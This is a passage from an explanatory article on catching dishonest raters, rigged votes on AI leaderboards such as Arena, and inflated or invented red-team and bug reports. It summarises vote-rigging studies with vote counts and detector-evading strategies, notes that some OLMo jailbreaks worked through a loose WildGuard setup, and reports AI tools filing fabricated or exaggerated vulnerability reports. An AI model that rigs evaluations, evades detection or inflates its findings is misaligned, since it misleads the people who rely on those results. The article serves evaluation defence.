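Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, start from the easier assumption that most raters are honest. They use a simpler version of the Dawid–Skene model in which each rater has a single accuracy, p. With two labels, a rater's skill is s = 2p − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. If two independent raters agree on a share g of the items, then on average

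2g − 1 = s₁ × s₂.

Ann's skill is 0.8 and Cal's is 0.2. They agree on 116 of the 200 replies, or 58%, and 2 × 0.58 − 1 is 0.16, the product of their skills. One list of skills therefore accounts for the agreement between every pair of honest raters. Mathematicians call a table of such products a rank-one matrix. A dishonest rater's agreement with the others doesn't have to fit this pattern.

The algorithm makes several estimates of each rater's skill, one from her agreement with each of the other raters. It discards a set number of the highest and lowest estimates, averages the rest, and repeats the process with the new averages. A few dishonest raters can't distort the average much, because the algorithm discards the most extreme estimates.

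Ma and Olshevsky added corrupted workers to 17 public datasets and compared their algorithm with 12 existing methods. It performed best on 16 of the datasets. On the other one, the ordinary workers didn't appear to be reliable either. On five large datasets, it was the only method that still worked when around half the workers were corrupted. But it wasn't always the best on the original data, so an owner whose raters are all honest may lose some accuracy by using it.

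The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results. The share of dishonest raters that the algorithm is guaranteed to tolerate shrinks as the crowd grows, but so slowly that it would still be about 16% for a crowd of 10 billion. In simulations, dishonest raters did the most harm when they coordinated closely and shared tasks with many other people. An owner can make this harder by assigning items at random.

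The dishonesty in these tests is simulated. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) also simulates unreliable labellers, using real data on toxic comments and on preferences between models' replies. Such results show how a detector handles the behaviour its designers programmed, but a planter who lies on 50 items out of 1,000 may be much harder to find. The methods also need to link each person's ratings, so they work best with identity checks and are difficult to apply to anonymous public votes.

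A simpler defence limits the influence of dishonest raters without identifying them. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2024) study the case where each rater reports "high" or "low" and at most k raters are dishonest. The owner drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. Suppose nine people rate a reply, at most two are dishonest, and six vote "harmful" while three vote "safe". Dropping two votes from each side leaves four for "harmful" and one for "safe", so the result is 80% harmful. Guo and Kong prove that this rule minimises the worst-case regret, measured by absolute error, provided the dishonest share stays below a certain limit. Their proof assumes that honest raters are all equally accurate.

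Some raters may exaggerate a real preference instead of inventing one. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines this in training, where people's ratings shape the model. It shows that one strategic labeller can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. But with k labellers, a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting can serve them k times worse than the best possible outcome. The paper proposes a compromise that uses the median of the labellers' estimated preferences, which reduces the incentive to lie under certain assumptions. Evaluation differs from training, but raters have the same incentive to exaggerate when an evaluation's owner averages their scores.

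### Paying raters according to one another's answers

An owner can also try to pay raters in a way that rewards honesty when nobody can verify the answers. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a rater by how her answers relate to other raters' answers. The simplest rule pays two raters whenever they agree. This discourages raters from answering honestly when they expect to be in the minority, and they earn the most when they all give the same answer to every question.

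Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, trace how later rules dealt with this. The main idea came from Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013: reward two raters for agreeing on the same item, but penalise them if one person's answer to one item matches the other's answer to a different item. In the simplest case, the payment is

(1 if they agree on a shared item) − (1 if their answers to two different items match).

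Suppose half the replies are harmful and two honest raters are each right 80% of the time. They agree on the same reply with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and their answers to different replies match 50% of the time, so each earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 on average. If both always say "safe", they get both the reward and the penalty every time, so they earn nothing.

Raters gain nothing from lazy agreement under this rule, but two raters who both reverse every answer also earn 0.18, so their score doesn't distinguish them from an honest pair. A pair who settle their answer to each item in advance earn more. If they say "harmful" half the time, their answers always match on the same item and match only half the time on different items, so they earn 0.50 on average. The theory excludes this by assuming that raters report without knowing each other's answers, which may not be true of raters who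 share a chat group.

The rule can also fail when items differ in kind. In an example from Mandal and colleagues with three types of question, honest raters score about −0.08 on average, while someone who always says "no" scores about +0.15. The same problem could arise in AI evaluation, where a set of ratings may mix harmless requests, which nearly everyone rates "safe", with dangerous ones. Their corrected rule compares agreement on each question with the rate expected by chance for the particular questions involved. They tested it in simulations based on reports from users of a maps service, so the results don't show how paid raters would respond to it.

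Like the threat of lost wages, peer prediction won't deter a planter whose sponsor pays for the result. It is more useful for keeping ordinary raters attentive, which gives the owner more reliable ratings to compare with the planter's.

### How filters remove honest dissent

An honest rater can have the same agreement rates as a dishonest one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items contain slang from a community that only one rater knows. She recognises insults that the other raters miss, so she disagrees with the majority on half of those items. She agrees with the majority on 95% of all items and 50% of the slang items, the same rates as the rater who favours B, but here the majority is wrong. Removing her would make the test worse while raising the measured agreement between raters.

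Gold questions may not protect an honest rater who disagrees with the majority, because their answers may come from people who miss the same things the majority does. Steinhardt and colleagues' method has a similar limit. It defines a reliable rater as one who agrees with the owner on average, so it can protect the owner's standard from a dishonest crowd but can't show that the standard is fair.

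Filtering raters can change the verdict on a large share of items. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random selections of that person's ratings. People with above-median inconsistency gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

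The paper's appendix describes a simulation that sampled five annotators for each prompt. Using only the consistent half flipped 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, so the percentage is best read as a sign that the effect is large. The direction of the effect is clearer, since removing the inconsistent annotators raised the average harm rating. An owner who filters raters this way may therefore conclude that a model is more dangerous without learning anything new about it.

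The study doesn't show that the removed annotators were dishonest, or even wrong. Its measure of inconsistency could also penalise careful people. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so an annotator might have good reason to rate a mild question about self-harm 5 and a dangerous one 95.

Their evidence from repeated items is easier to interpret. In another dataset, PRISM, one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such conflicts were common. The median annotator in PRISM gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the similar pairs they had rated, and the median in PluriHarms did so on 37%. Because so many honest people contradict themselves, inconsistency is weak evidence of planting, and the rater who always votes for B would show no inconsistency.

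Repeats are still a cheap way to measure how much noise the ratings contain. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, and at least 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters on the basis of repeats produces better models.

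Before excluding a rater, the owner can ask them to explain a few disputed judgements, and ask someone with the same background to rate those items without seeing the earlier answers. In the slang example, a second speaker would probably spot the same insults. If the verdict on a model still depends on whether the owner keeps a particular group of raters, the owner should publish the results both with and without that group and explain who was left out.

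## Detecting coordinated votes on public leaderboards

The operator of a public leaderboard doesn't choose who votes, and has no reference answers to check the votes against because visitors write their own questions. Voting is still a common way to rank models. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari et al., 2025) lists 24 leaderboards for text, images, speech and video, nine of which relied on votes.

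On Arena, the best-known public leaderboard, visitors type a prompt, vote for the better of two replies from unnamed models, and then learn the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names are revealed count towards the ranking.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two models' ratings determines how often each one wins. On the scale familiar from chess,

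P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. A model that leads by 100 points should win 64% of the votes, and one that leads by ten points should win 51.4%. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes together, so each rating depends on the others. If B starts beating C more often, A's earlier wins over B look more impressive and A's rating rises too. A vote can therefore move a model that wasn't in the comparison.

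### Why the names are hidden

A voter who can't tell which reply came from the model she favours will hurt it as often as she helps it. If she recognises its replies 95% of the time, 100 votes will give it about 95 wins and five losses.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* tested how well a simple text classifier could recognise 22 models that were then on the site. With the most revealing prompts, the classifier identified most of them with over 95% accuracy. Reply length alone was enough to do better than guessing. Castle noticed company-level habits in a small informal test, but that test doesn't show that anyone could identify the models reliably.

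Arena discards votes when a response reveals the model's name. It can't also remove style, because style is part of what people are voting on. Anonymity gives the least protection against a developer promoting its own model, since the developer knows better than anyone else how that model writes.

### What the 2025 simulations found

Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many false votes it would take to change the ranking. Both worked offline with about 1.7 million past votes and added no false votes to the real leaderboard. Their estimates reflect the site's models, traffic and rating method at that time.

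*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* assumed an adversary who could recognise the target model 95% of the time and voted only when it seemed to be present.

| Change in the target's rank | False votes | Comparisons viewed |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
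| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |

Any one of 129 models appears in only about one comparison in 65, so the adversary goes through far more comparisons than it casts votes. The operator can see all of those comparisons, which leave a much larger trace than the votes alone.

According to the study, moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but its tables contain two exceptions. Pushing the third-placed model down to fourth took 3,125 votes, and lifting the fourth-placed model to third took 1,236. The third-placed model had 77,509 genuine votes, about four times as many as either neighbour.

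A rating based on many votes is hard to shift. Suppose two models each win half their comparisons against equally rated opponents, and somebody adds 500 false wins to each. If a model has 50,000 genuine votes, its win rate rises from 50% to 50.5% and its rating rises by about three points. If a new model has 1,000 genuine votes, its win rate rises to 66.7% and its rating rises by 120 points.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model can join the ranking, and most models have more by then. If the votes predate the model's public release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has enough new ones. An earlier version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave increased sampling of new and leading models as an example of how the site adjusts its comparisons. Sampling a new model more often brings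 in genuine votes sooner, but it also gives a dishonest voter more chances to vote on that model. Arena reweights the votes so that sampling rates don't bias the scores, but this doesn't correct for false votes.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) counted every comparison as a vote, so their figures correspond to the right-hand column of the table. They added 20,000 votes under ideal conditions, with the models' names known. Voting only on comparisons that included the target model moved it up about four places on average. A stronger strategy, which also used comparisons between other models, moved it up about ten. They write in the abstract that hundreds of votes can be enough, but they used 20,000 for these main results. The target model in the detailed tests also started in 92nd place, and low-ranked models are generally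 easier to move.

The stronger strategy still raised the target model five or six places when that model never appeared in any comparison. An operator who examines only the votes for a suspiciously successful model could therefore miss the false ones. When 100,000 honest votes from other users arrived at the same time, the gain fell by only about one place.

In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the adversary had to recognise the models from their replies. The average gain was five places for an adversary with the full voting history and three for one who could see only the public ratings. Publishing every vote lets outsiders check the ranking, but it also helps someone trying to distort it. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now out of date, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025. Arena now promises to release only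 a fraction of its data.

### Checks on voting patterns

The simplest check looks for a long run of identical votes. Someone who votes only when a target model appears will skip most comparisons or call them ties. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that discarded a user's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row. The rule removed 80% of the gain from the strategy of skipping every comparison without the target, but it has no effect on someone whose other votes vary.

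A likelihood test compares a user's votes with those of ordinary users. For each vote xᵢ, the operator estimates the probability that an ordinary user would have made the same choice, then calculates

T = −2 × Σ ln P(xᵢ).

Unlikely votes make T larger. The operator simulates many honest users and counts how often their T is at least as large as this user's. If that happens less than 1% of the time, the test flags the user.

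Suppose a user judges 20 pairs in which the favourite normally wins 70% of the votes. An honest user would vote against the favourite about six times. The probability that an honest user does so 12 or more times is 0.5%, so the test flags a user with 12 such votes. It doesn't flag a user with 11, because the probability of 11 or more is 1.7%.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that this test could catch people who voted at random on the models they didn't care about, but easily missed those whose other votes followed the public ranking. The paper proposed publishing slightly altered ratings and keeping the true ones private, so that anyone copying the public ranking would follow the wrong pattern. More alteration improved detection but put more models in the wrong order, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish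 a ranking. The approach would also be hard to combine with releasing the votes, since anyone could use them to calculate the true ratings.

Min and colleagues found a similar weakness. The likelihood test detected one version of their stronger strategy, but an adapted version cut the detection rate to 20% and kept more than 85% of the gain. Another version was hard to detect even without adaptation.

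A third defence discards a vote for the underdog if known win rates give the favourite more than a set chance of winning. Because it checks each vote separately, it still works when someone uses several accounts. The table shows how many places the target gained with this defence in use.

| Discard upsets when the favourite's expected win rate exceeds | Simple strategy | Stronger strategy, full voting history | Stronger strategy, public ratings only |
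|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 80% | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 70% | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Min and colleagues report that the stronger strategies gained over six places even at the filter's strictest setting. The filter does not remove votes in close contests, where a few false votes matter most.

The filter also distorts honest results. If a favourite would win 75% of honest votes, the strictest setting discards the other 25%, so the favourite wins every remaining vote. The filter is of little use for a new model, which has no reliable win rates yet. If an established model improves, the filter may discard the votes that reflect the improvement.

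### False votes and minority taste

Suppose 70% of users prefer a model that gives long answers to one that gives short answers, and one user always prefers the short ones. She compares the two models 20 times and votes against the favourite every time. Under the likelihood test, the chance of this is about one in 29 billion, so she looks much more suspicious than the user with 12 such votes. The test treats every vote as an independent draw from the average user's preferences, but a real person's tastes are consistent from one vote to the next.

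Removing voters who prefer short answers widens a long-winded model's lead even if the models themselves don't change. With 70% of the votes, the long-winded model leads by 147 points. If the operator removes half the voters who prefer short answers, the model's share rises to 82% and its lead to 268 points.

The operator can check whether a user's votes follow a style or a company. A user who likes brevity is likely to choose short replies from every developer, while one paid to promote a developer is likely to favour its models whatever the length of their replies. The check can't always separate the two, because one company's models may share a style that some people honestly like.

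An expert's disagreement with a vote is weak evidence of coordination. Surge AI, which sells data services to AI developers, disagreed with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it checked, but it was criticising voters' taste for impressive formatting, not alleging fraud. A sudden change in the ranking is also weak evidence, because careless votes can shift models by several places without any coordination, according to research cited by Suri and colleagues.

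An operator can adjust the ratings for known biases instead of deleting unusual votes. Arena does this with "style control", which estimates the effect of features such as length and separates it from the rest of the rating. This keeps the minority's votes but doesn't defend against false ones. Min and colleagues' stronger strategies still gained about four places on average on a version of the leaderboard that controlled for length.

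### Limits on accounts

Login requirements and voting limits make false votes more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates an adversary's cost as

(N/m) × a + N × c + d,

where N is the number of comparisons, m is the limit per account, a is the price of an account, c is the cost of each comparison and d is the one-off cost of learning to recognise the target. The number of accounts, N/m, rounds up. With no defences, d accounts for nearly all of the cost, and the study put it at $440. With a limit of 100 comparisons per account, the move from fifth place to first would take 2,060 accounts.

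The operator could also refuse to count repeated prompts. The study estimated this would add about $2.20 per comparison to the adversary's costs, or around $450,000 for the same move. The estimate assumes the adversary has to train a new classifier for every prompt. Min and colleagues found that their classifier still worked well on prompts it hadn't seen in training, so the real cost could be much lower.

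Requiring a login also links each person's votes, which is necessary for the likelihood test. But it may change who votes and what they ask, and attackers can buy accounts, as they can on data-work platforms.

False votes, like planted test items, can escape notice when they are spread across many accounts. Suppose 100 accounts each judge five pairs of models, and in each pair honest users prefer one model 70% of the time. Each account votes against the favourite in four of its five pairs. An honest user would do this at least four times out of five about 3% of the time, so no single account would be flagged at the 1% threshold. But together the accounts have cast 400 of their 500 votes against the favourites, when honest users would be expected to cast about 150.

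Castle recommends linking accounts through similar email addresses, related devices, shared networks and synchronised activity. It also warns that someone could keep accounts quiet for months and use them only when a betting market is about to settle, so a check limited to newly opened accounts would miss them.

### What Arena does now

In its old policy, LMArena listed Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, as a concern and said it planned to add statistical methods and optional logins. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in September 2025 the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena describes these users' votes as "arbitrary", which fits people who click at random but not people with unusual tastes. The entry gives no threshold, error rate or count of removed votes, so readers can't tell how many honest voters the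 filter affects.

In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters for revealed identities and poor-quality data more consistently, and extended the removal of duplicate votes to its image and video rankings. It reported minimal changes in rank but warned that scores might change more for models with few votes. In March, it limited voting on a video comparison to the person who wrote the prompt. Before that, other members of its Discord community could vote too.

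Arena also increased the number of genuine votes, which dilutes any fixed number of false ones. Since March, it has turned 10% of its ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two random models, and in May it began counting those votes. The new votes were biased towards the reply on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the user had been chatting with. Arena kept the votes and corrected for both biases in the ratings.

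It isn't entirely clear how strictly Arena limits voting. Arena invites people in its FAQ to vote as often as they like, but the 2025 research done with its developers listed rate limits among the existing defences. The current policy allows changes in sampling to protect "leaderboard integrity" but doesn't name a specific defence against fraudulent votes. Arena may have good reason to keep the details private, since people can adapt to a published rule.

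As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of these safeguards on the live site. Castle points out that the 2025 studies can't show what it would cost to manipulate Arena today. Outsiders can recalculate ratings from the data Arena releases, but they can't identify the filter's mistakes unless the data includes the votes Arena removed.

If Arena gave outsiders a private copy of its system, they could measure the filter's sensitivity and false-positive rate without affecting the public ranking. They would need to try several voting strategies, including ones adapted to the filter, because the 2025 defences that stopped a simple strategy often failed against a better one.

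## Verifying red-team reports

Unlike a leaderboard vote, which records a preference and can't be checked against the facts, a red-team report contains a factual claim that a particular model gave a particular reply when prompted in a particular way. The developer, or whoever else receives the report, can test much of that claim by prompting the model again.

| Fault in the report | Example | Check most likely to expose it |
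|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | The tester makes up a harmful reply that the model never gave | The developer's logs, then a rerun |
| Inflated severity | The reply is real, but holds nothing that a school textbook doesn't | A separate judgement of severity |
| Duplication or padding | Ten reports describe one weakness in different words | Comparison with earlier reports and their causes |
| Omission | The tester finds an attack that works and leaves it out | Known flaws placed in the test, or a second team |

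An honest tester can produce any of these except an outright invention, by overrating a danger, not knowing about an earlier report or missing something.

### What the tester has to supply

A reviewer can't rerun an attack without knowing the exact model version, because developers sometimes update a model without changing its public name. The reviewer also needs to know the settings, including the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is), the standing instructions the model received before the user's message, and any filter that screens its replies.

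The tester should also supply the full transcript. A screenshot of the last reply may omit an earlier turn in which the tester typed the harmful text and asked the model to repeat it.

Testers often leave out the number of attempts, and a true report can mislead badly without it. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, written for a red-teaming contest, points out that if a system behaves properly 99% of the time, finding one failure takes 100 guesses on average. A tester who reports that failure without mentioning the other 99 attempts hasn't made anything up, but readers will assume the model fails far more often than it does.

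### Comparing the report with the logs

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually look up the reported exchange in its logs. If the log for that account and period is complete and the exchange isn't in it, the tester didn't get the reply in the way described. The log also shows the real number of attempts. A tester might report three successes in three tries when the log shows 60 tries, a success rate of 5%.

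This check doesn't always work. A tester who runs an openly released model on their own computer leaves no record in the developer's logs, and some developers delete logs early to protect users' privacy. A tester can also hide failed attempts by making them from a second account, unless identity checks prevent it. The developer controls the log and may want a damaging report to look false, so for a paid test, it's safer to have an outside party keep a copy of the log.

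### Rerunning the attack

The reviewer next repeats the attack on the same version with the same settings, starting a fresh conversation each time. Suppose it works in 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. Twenty attempts is a small sample, so the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 15% to 52%. The reviewer has confirmed that the attack works, but can't yet say whether it works one time in seven or every other time.

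If none of the 20 attempts works, the result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%, because an attack with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). Failure to reproduce an attack therefore doesn't prove that the tester invented it.

Whether 20 attempts are enough depends on the success rate the tester claimed. The table gives the number of attempts that must all fail before a reviewer can reject a claimed rate with 95% confidence.

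| Claimed success rate | Failures in a row needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Twenty failed attempts to reproduce an attack are strong evidence against a tester's claim that it works half the time, but almost no evidence against a claim that it works once in a hundred tries. A 1% success rate can still matter if the reply is very dangerous, since an attacker can keep trying.

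A rerun may show that an attack works, but less often than the tester claimed. If the tester reported 18 successes in 20 attempts and the reviewer gets 6 in 20, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 4,000 comparisons. Different settings are a common innocent explanation, and the quickest way to find the difference is to ask the tester to repeat the attack while the reviewer watches.

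Smaller gaps between the reported success rate and the rerun often come from reporting only the best result. If an honest tester tries 40 prompts five times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 30%, there is about a 71% chance that at least one will work four or five times. If the tester reports that prompt as "80% effective or better", the reviewer's rerun will probably show a lower rate. The reviewer should therefore ask how many prompts the tester tried, as well as how many times they tried the successful one.

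Rerunning the reported prompt tests only whether that prompt works. The reviewer has to write new prompts of the same type to learn whether the model has a general weakness. An attack that stops working after a trivial change of wording is real, but much easier to fix than a general weakness.

### Scoring the replies and judging severity

As with the blind checks on reference answers, the person who scores the rerun shouldn't know what the tester claimed, or they may read weapon-building instructions into a vague reply. The reviewer can mix the 20 replies with 20 that the model gave to a plain version of the same request, remove the prompts, and have the scorer apply a written rule to all 40. If the scorer marks six of the attack replies as harmful and none of the others, the attack probably made a difference. If the scorer marks six of the attack replies and five of the others, the model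 was already giving such replies and the attack added little.

For technical subjects, the scorer needs to know the field. For example, a reply that uses the correct terms but gets the chemistry wrong may alarm a general reader and still be useless to anyone who tried to follow it.

Severity is a separate question, and someone other than the finder should judge it. It depends on what a person could do with the reply, how much skill they would need, how often the attack works and whether the same information is easy to find elsewhere. A tester paid by severity has a reason to make each of these look worse than it is. The developer has the opposite incentive, so it shouldn't judge severity alone either. Comparing each finding with past cases makes both biases easier to notice, because a reviewer can ask why it ranks above one that looked just as serious last year.

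### The DEF CON trial

In August 2024, organisers at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried out a system for reporting model flaws. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event, Generative Red Team 2. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

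Each report had to show that the model contradicted a statement in its model card, the public document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. The tester submitted prompts and replies with a written argument, and judges assessed whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. The card was deliberately written to include claims that no model could meet, so participants had plenty to challenge.

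The software recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could make the model look worse by submitting only its failures. Spot checks of these records showed that in several reports, the tester's argument didn't match the tester's own data. A judge who saw only the argument could not have noticed the mismatch. McGregor and colleagues don't say whether these testers were careless or dishonest.

A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged the reports. It checked each report quickly and fully reviewed only those that passed. Most failed the quick check, usually because the tester had shown a single example of a known kind of failure rather than a pattern.

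After the first day, the panel raised the reward for a report that justified a change to the model card tenfold, to $500. It also added a $50 reward for a single prompt that produced a violation. The panel went back over all the reports and paid more than 20 of these smaller bounties, mostly for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards by disguising their purpose. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect the $50 reward repeatedly, so the panel immediately made jailbreaks ineligible for it. A jailbreak could still earn $500 as part of a broader demonstration.

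One participant, a security engineer, shows both effects of the rules. He began with single-prompt jailbreaks and was annoyed when the panel rejected them, and again when it stopped paying for them. After several conversations with the judges, he built systematic demonstrations, won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early small payments. They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but capping it so that it doesn't attract padding.

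The event also showed why a reviewer needs the exact settings. While processing reports, the panel found that WildGuard, the filter protecting OLMo, had a looser setup than it had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it prompted OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, and OLMo didn't always refuse. Many of the reported jailbreaks worked partly because of this setup. The reports were accurate for the system at the event, but a stricter setup might have stopped those jailbreaks.

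McGregor and colleagues think the most powerful improvement they propose would be a way for testers to label each reply, for example as safe or unsafe. Without it, testers had to describe their judgements in free text, and the automatic scorers confused people more than they helped. They also suggest a reputation system, a template and a public list of accepted reports so that testers can see what others have already found. Judges sometimes needed outside knowledge, such as whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. McGregor and colleagues argue that a developer that can't judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use.

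The panel had an interest in the results. Its members came from the model's developer and an affiliated organisation. Under the rule in AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel paid a bounty when it changed its own documentation, so each payment was an admission that the model card had been wrong or incomplete. Participants could appeal to the event's organisers, and volunteers helped them argue their case. But no outside group appears to have re-examined the rejected reports, and several judges wrote the paper describing the judging. The Allen Institute had invited the attacks on a free research model, so it had less reason to call a finding insignificant than a company about to release a product would.

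### False reports and bounties at curl

Software security has a much longer record of paying strangers to report flaws than AI red-teaming does. curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, has an estimated 30 billion installations, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published unusually detailed figures on the reports it receives. The comparison with AI red-teaming is limited because a reviewer can usually settle whether a flaw exists in curl by reading and running the code, whereas a model may misbehave one time in 50.

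*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes an invented report from May 2025 about an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, but the function it named didn't exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it. Searching the code for the function's name would have taken seconds. An AI developer can do a similar check by looking up the tester's request in the log before anyone studies the transcript.

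| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 in total | About 15% |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double 2025 | 15% to 16% |

The first row comes from *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024) and the last from *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg blamed the collapse in 2025 on machine-written junk, on human researchers whom AI tools had misled, and on people who tried to pass off any discovery as a critical flaw. curl had paid around $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, after confirming 87 vulnerabilities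 and paying more than $100,000 in rewards.

The junk reports disappeared that spring. Ending the payments may have helped, but curl's figures can't show whether it did. The number of reports fell for a few weeks, while curl was also using a different reporting site, then climbed to a record after curl returned to the old site in March. Other projects that kept paying bounties, including Ruby and Rails, had never seen a comparable flood, according to figures Stenberg obtained from the reporting platform HackerOne. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he credits the disappearance of junk mainly to better AI tools, since maintainers elsewhere noticed it too.

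Even at the worst point, AI tools were useful to curl, and by February 2026 they had helped Stenberg find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. At that time he could often recognise machine-written reports by their perfect English, excessive politeness and bulleted lists. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of recent reports, and that they were typically accurate but too long. A reviewer who rejected reports for sounding like a chatbot would now reject nearly all the real findings.

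Exaggerated vulnerability reports remained a problem for longer than invented ones. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once in November. The service rated one as medium severity and 44 as low.

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
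| Completely wrong | 1 |

The patch suggested for the last of these would have created the weakness that the report warned about. The scanner had found a real problem in 41 cases, so its reports were good evidence that bugs existed but not that they were dangerous. An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had a similar result on a smaller scale. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and curl's team accepted one of them, according to @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026).

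However, curl had recently raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability because its overwhelmed maintainers wanted to stop treating far-fetched cases as security problems. Some of the 36 might have passed a year earlier. People who judge severity can have their own reasons to rate it lower, such as exhaustion. Since October 26, curl has reduced this risk by handling reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can follow and dispute its ratings. It keeps only the more serious reports private.

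Past exaggeration is also a poor reason to ignore a source. In September, an Anthropic employee using the same scanning service had reported a flaw that curl rated high severity, the project's first at that level since 2023.

### What checking costs

If a reviewer spends three hours on each report and 15% are valid, each valid finding takes 3 / 0.15 = 20 hours of checking. If 5% are valid, it takes 60 hours. At curl, the share of valid reports fell from roughly 15% to 5% in a year, while the number of reports doubled.

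A short first check can save much of the time reviewers lose to invalid reports. Suppose five of 100 reports are valid, and fully reviewing all 100 would take 300 hours, or 60 hours per valid finding. A 15-minute check could confirm that the model version exists, that the exchange is in the log, and that nobody has already reported the flaw. If this check removes 76 of the 95 invalid reports and none of the valid ones, the checks take 25 hours and full reviews of the remaining 24 reports take 72, so each valid finding takes about 19 hours. If the check also wrongly removes one of the five valid reports, the time per finding rises only to about 24 hours, but one real flaw goes unfixed. The reviewer should reread a random sample of the rejected reports to estimate how often this happens.

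Quick checks save less time when reports improve. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides from an October talk, Stenberg (2026) puts the work at hours to days per issue and notes that better reports take longer to assess. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* mentions about ten new reports a day. At three hours each, they would take 30 hours of work a day, or nearly four people working full time.

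Earlier in the year, the pressure had led curl's maintainers to refuse all vulnerability reports for July. Stenberg (2026) calls this possibly their best decision in a long while, and he knew of no harm from it. But a developer about to release a dangerous model could hardly refuse reports for a month. Anyone who wanted a real flaw to go unnoticed would benefit from a flood of plausible reports about other things, even if all the reports were true.

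Some people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg decided against it, partly because international payments are a burden to administer and partly because a fee would put off some people with real findings.

### Flaws that nobody reports

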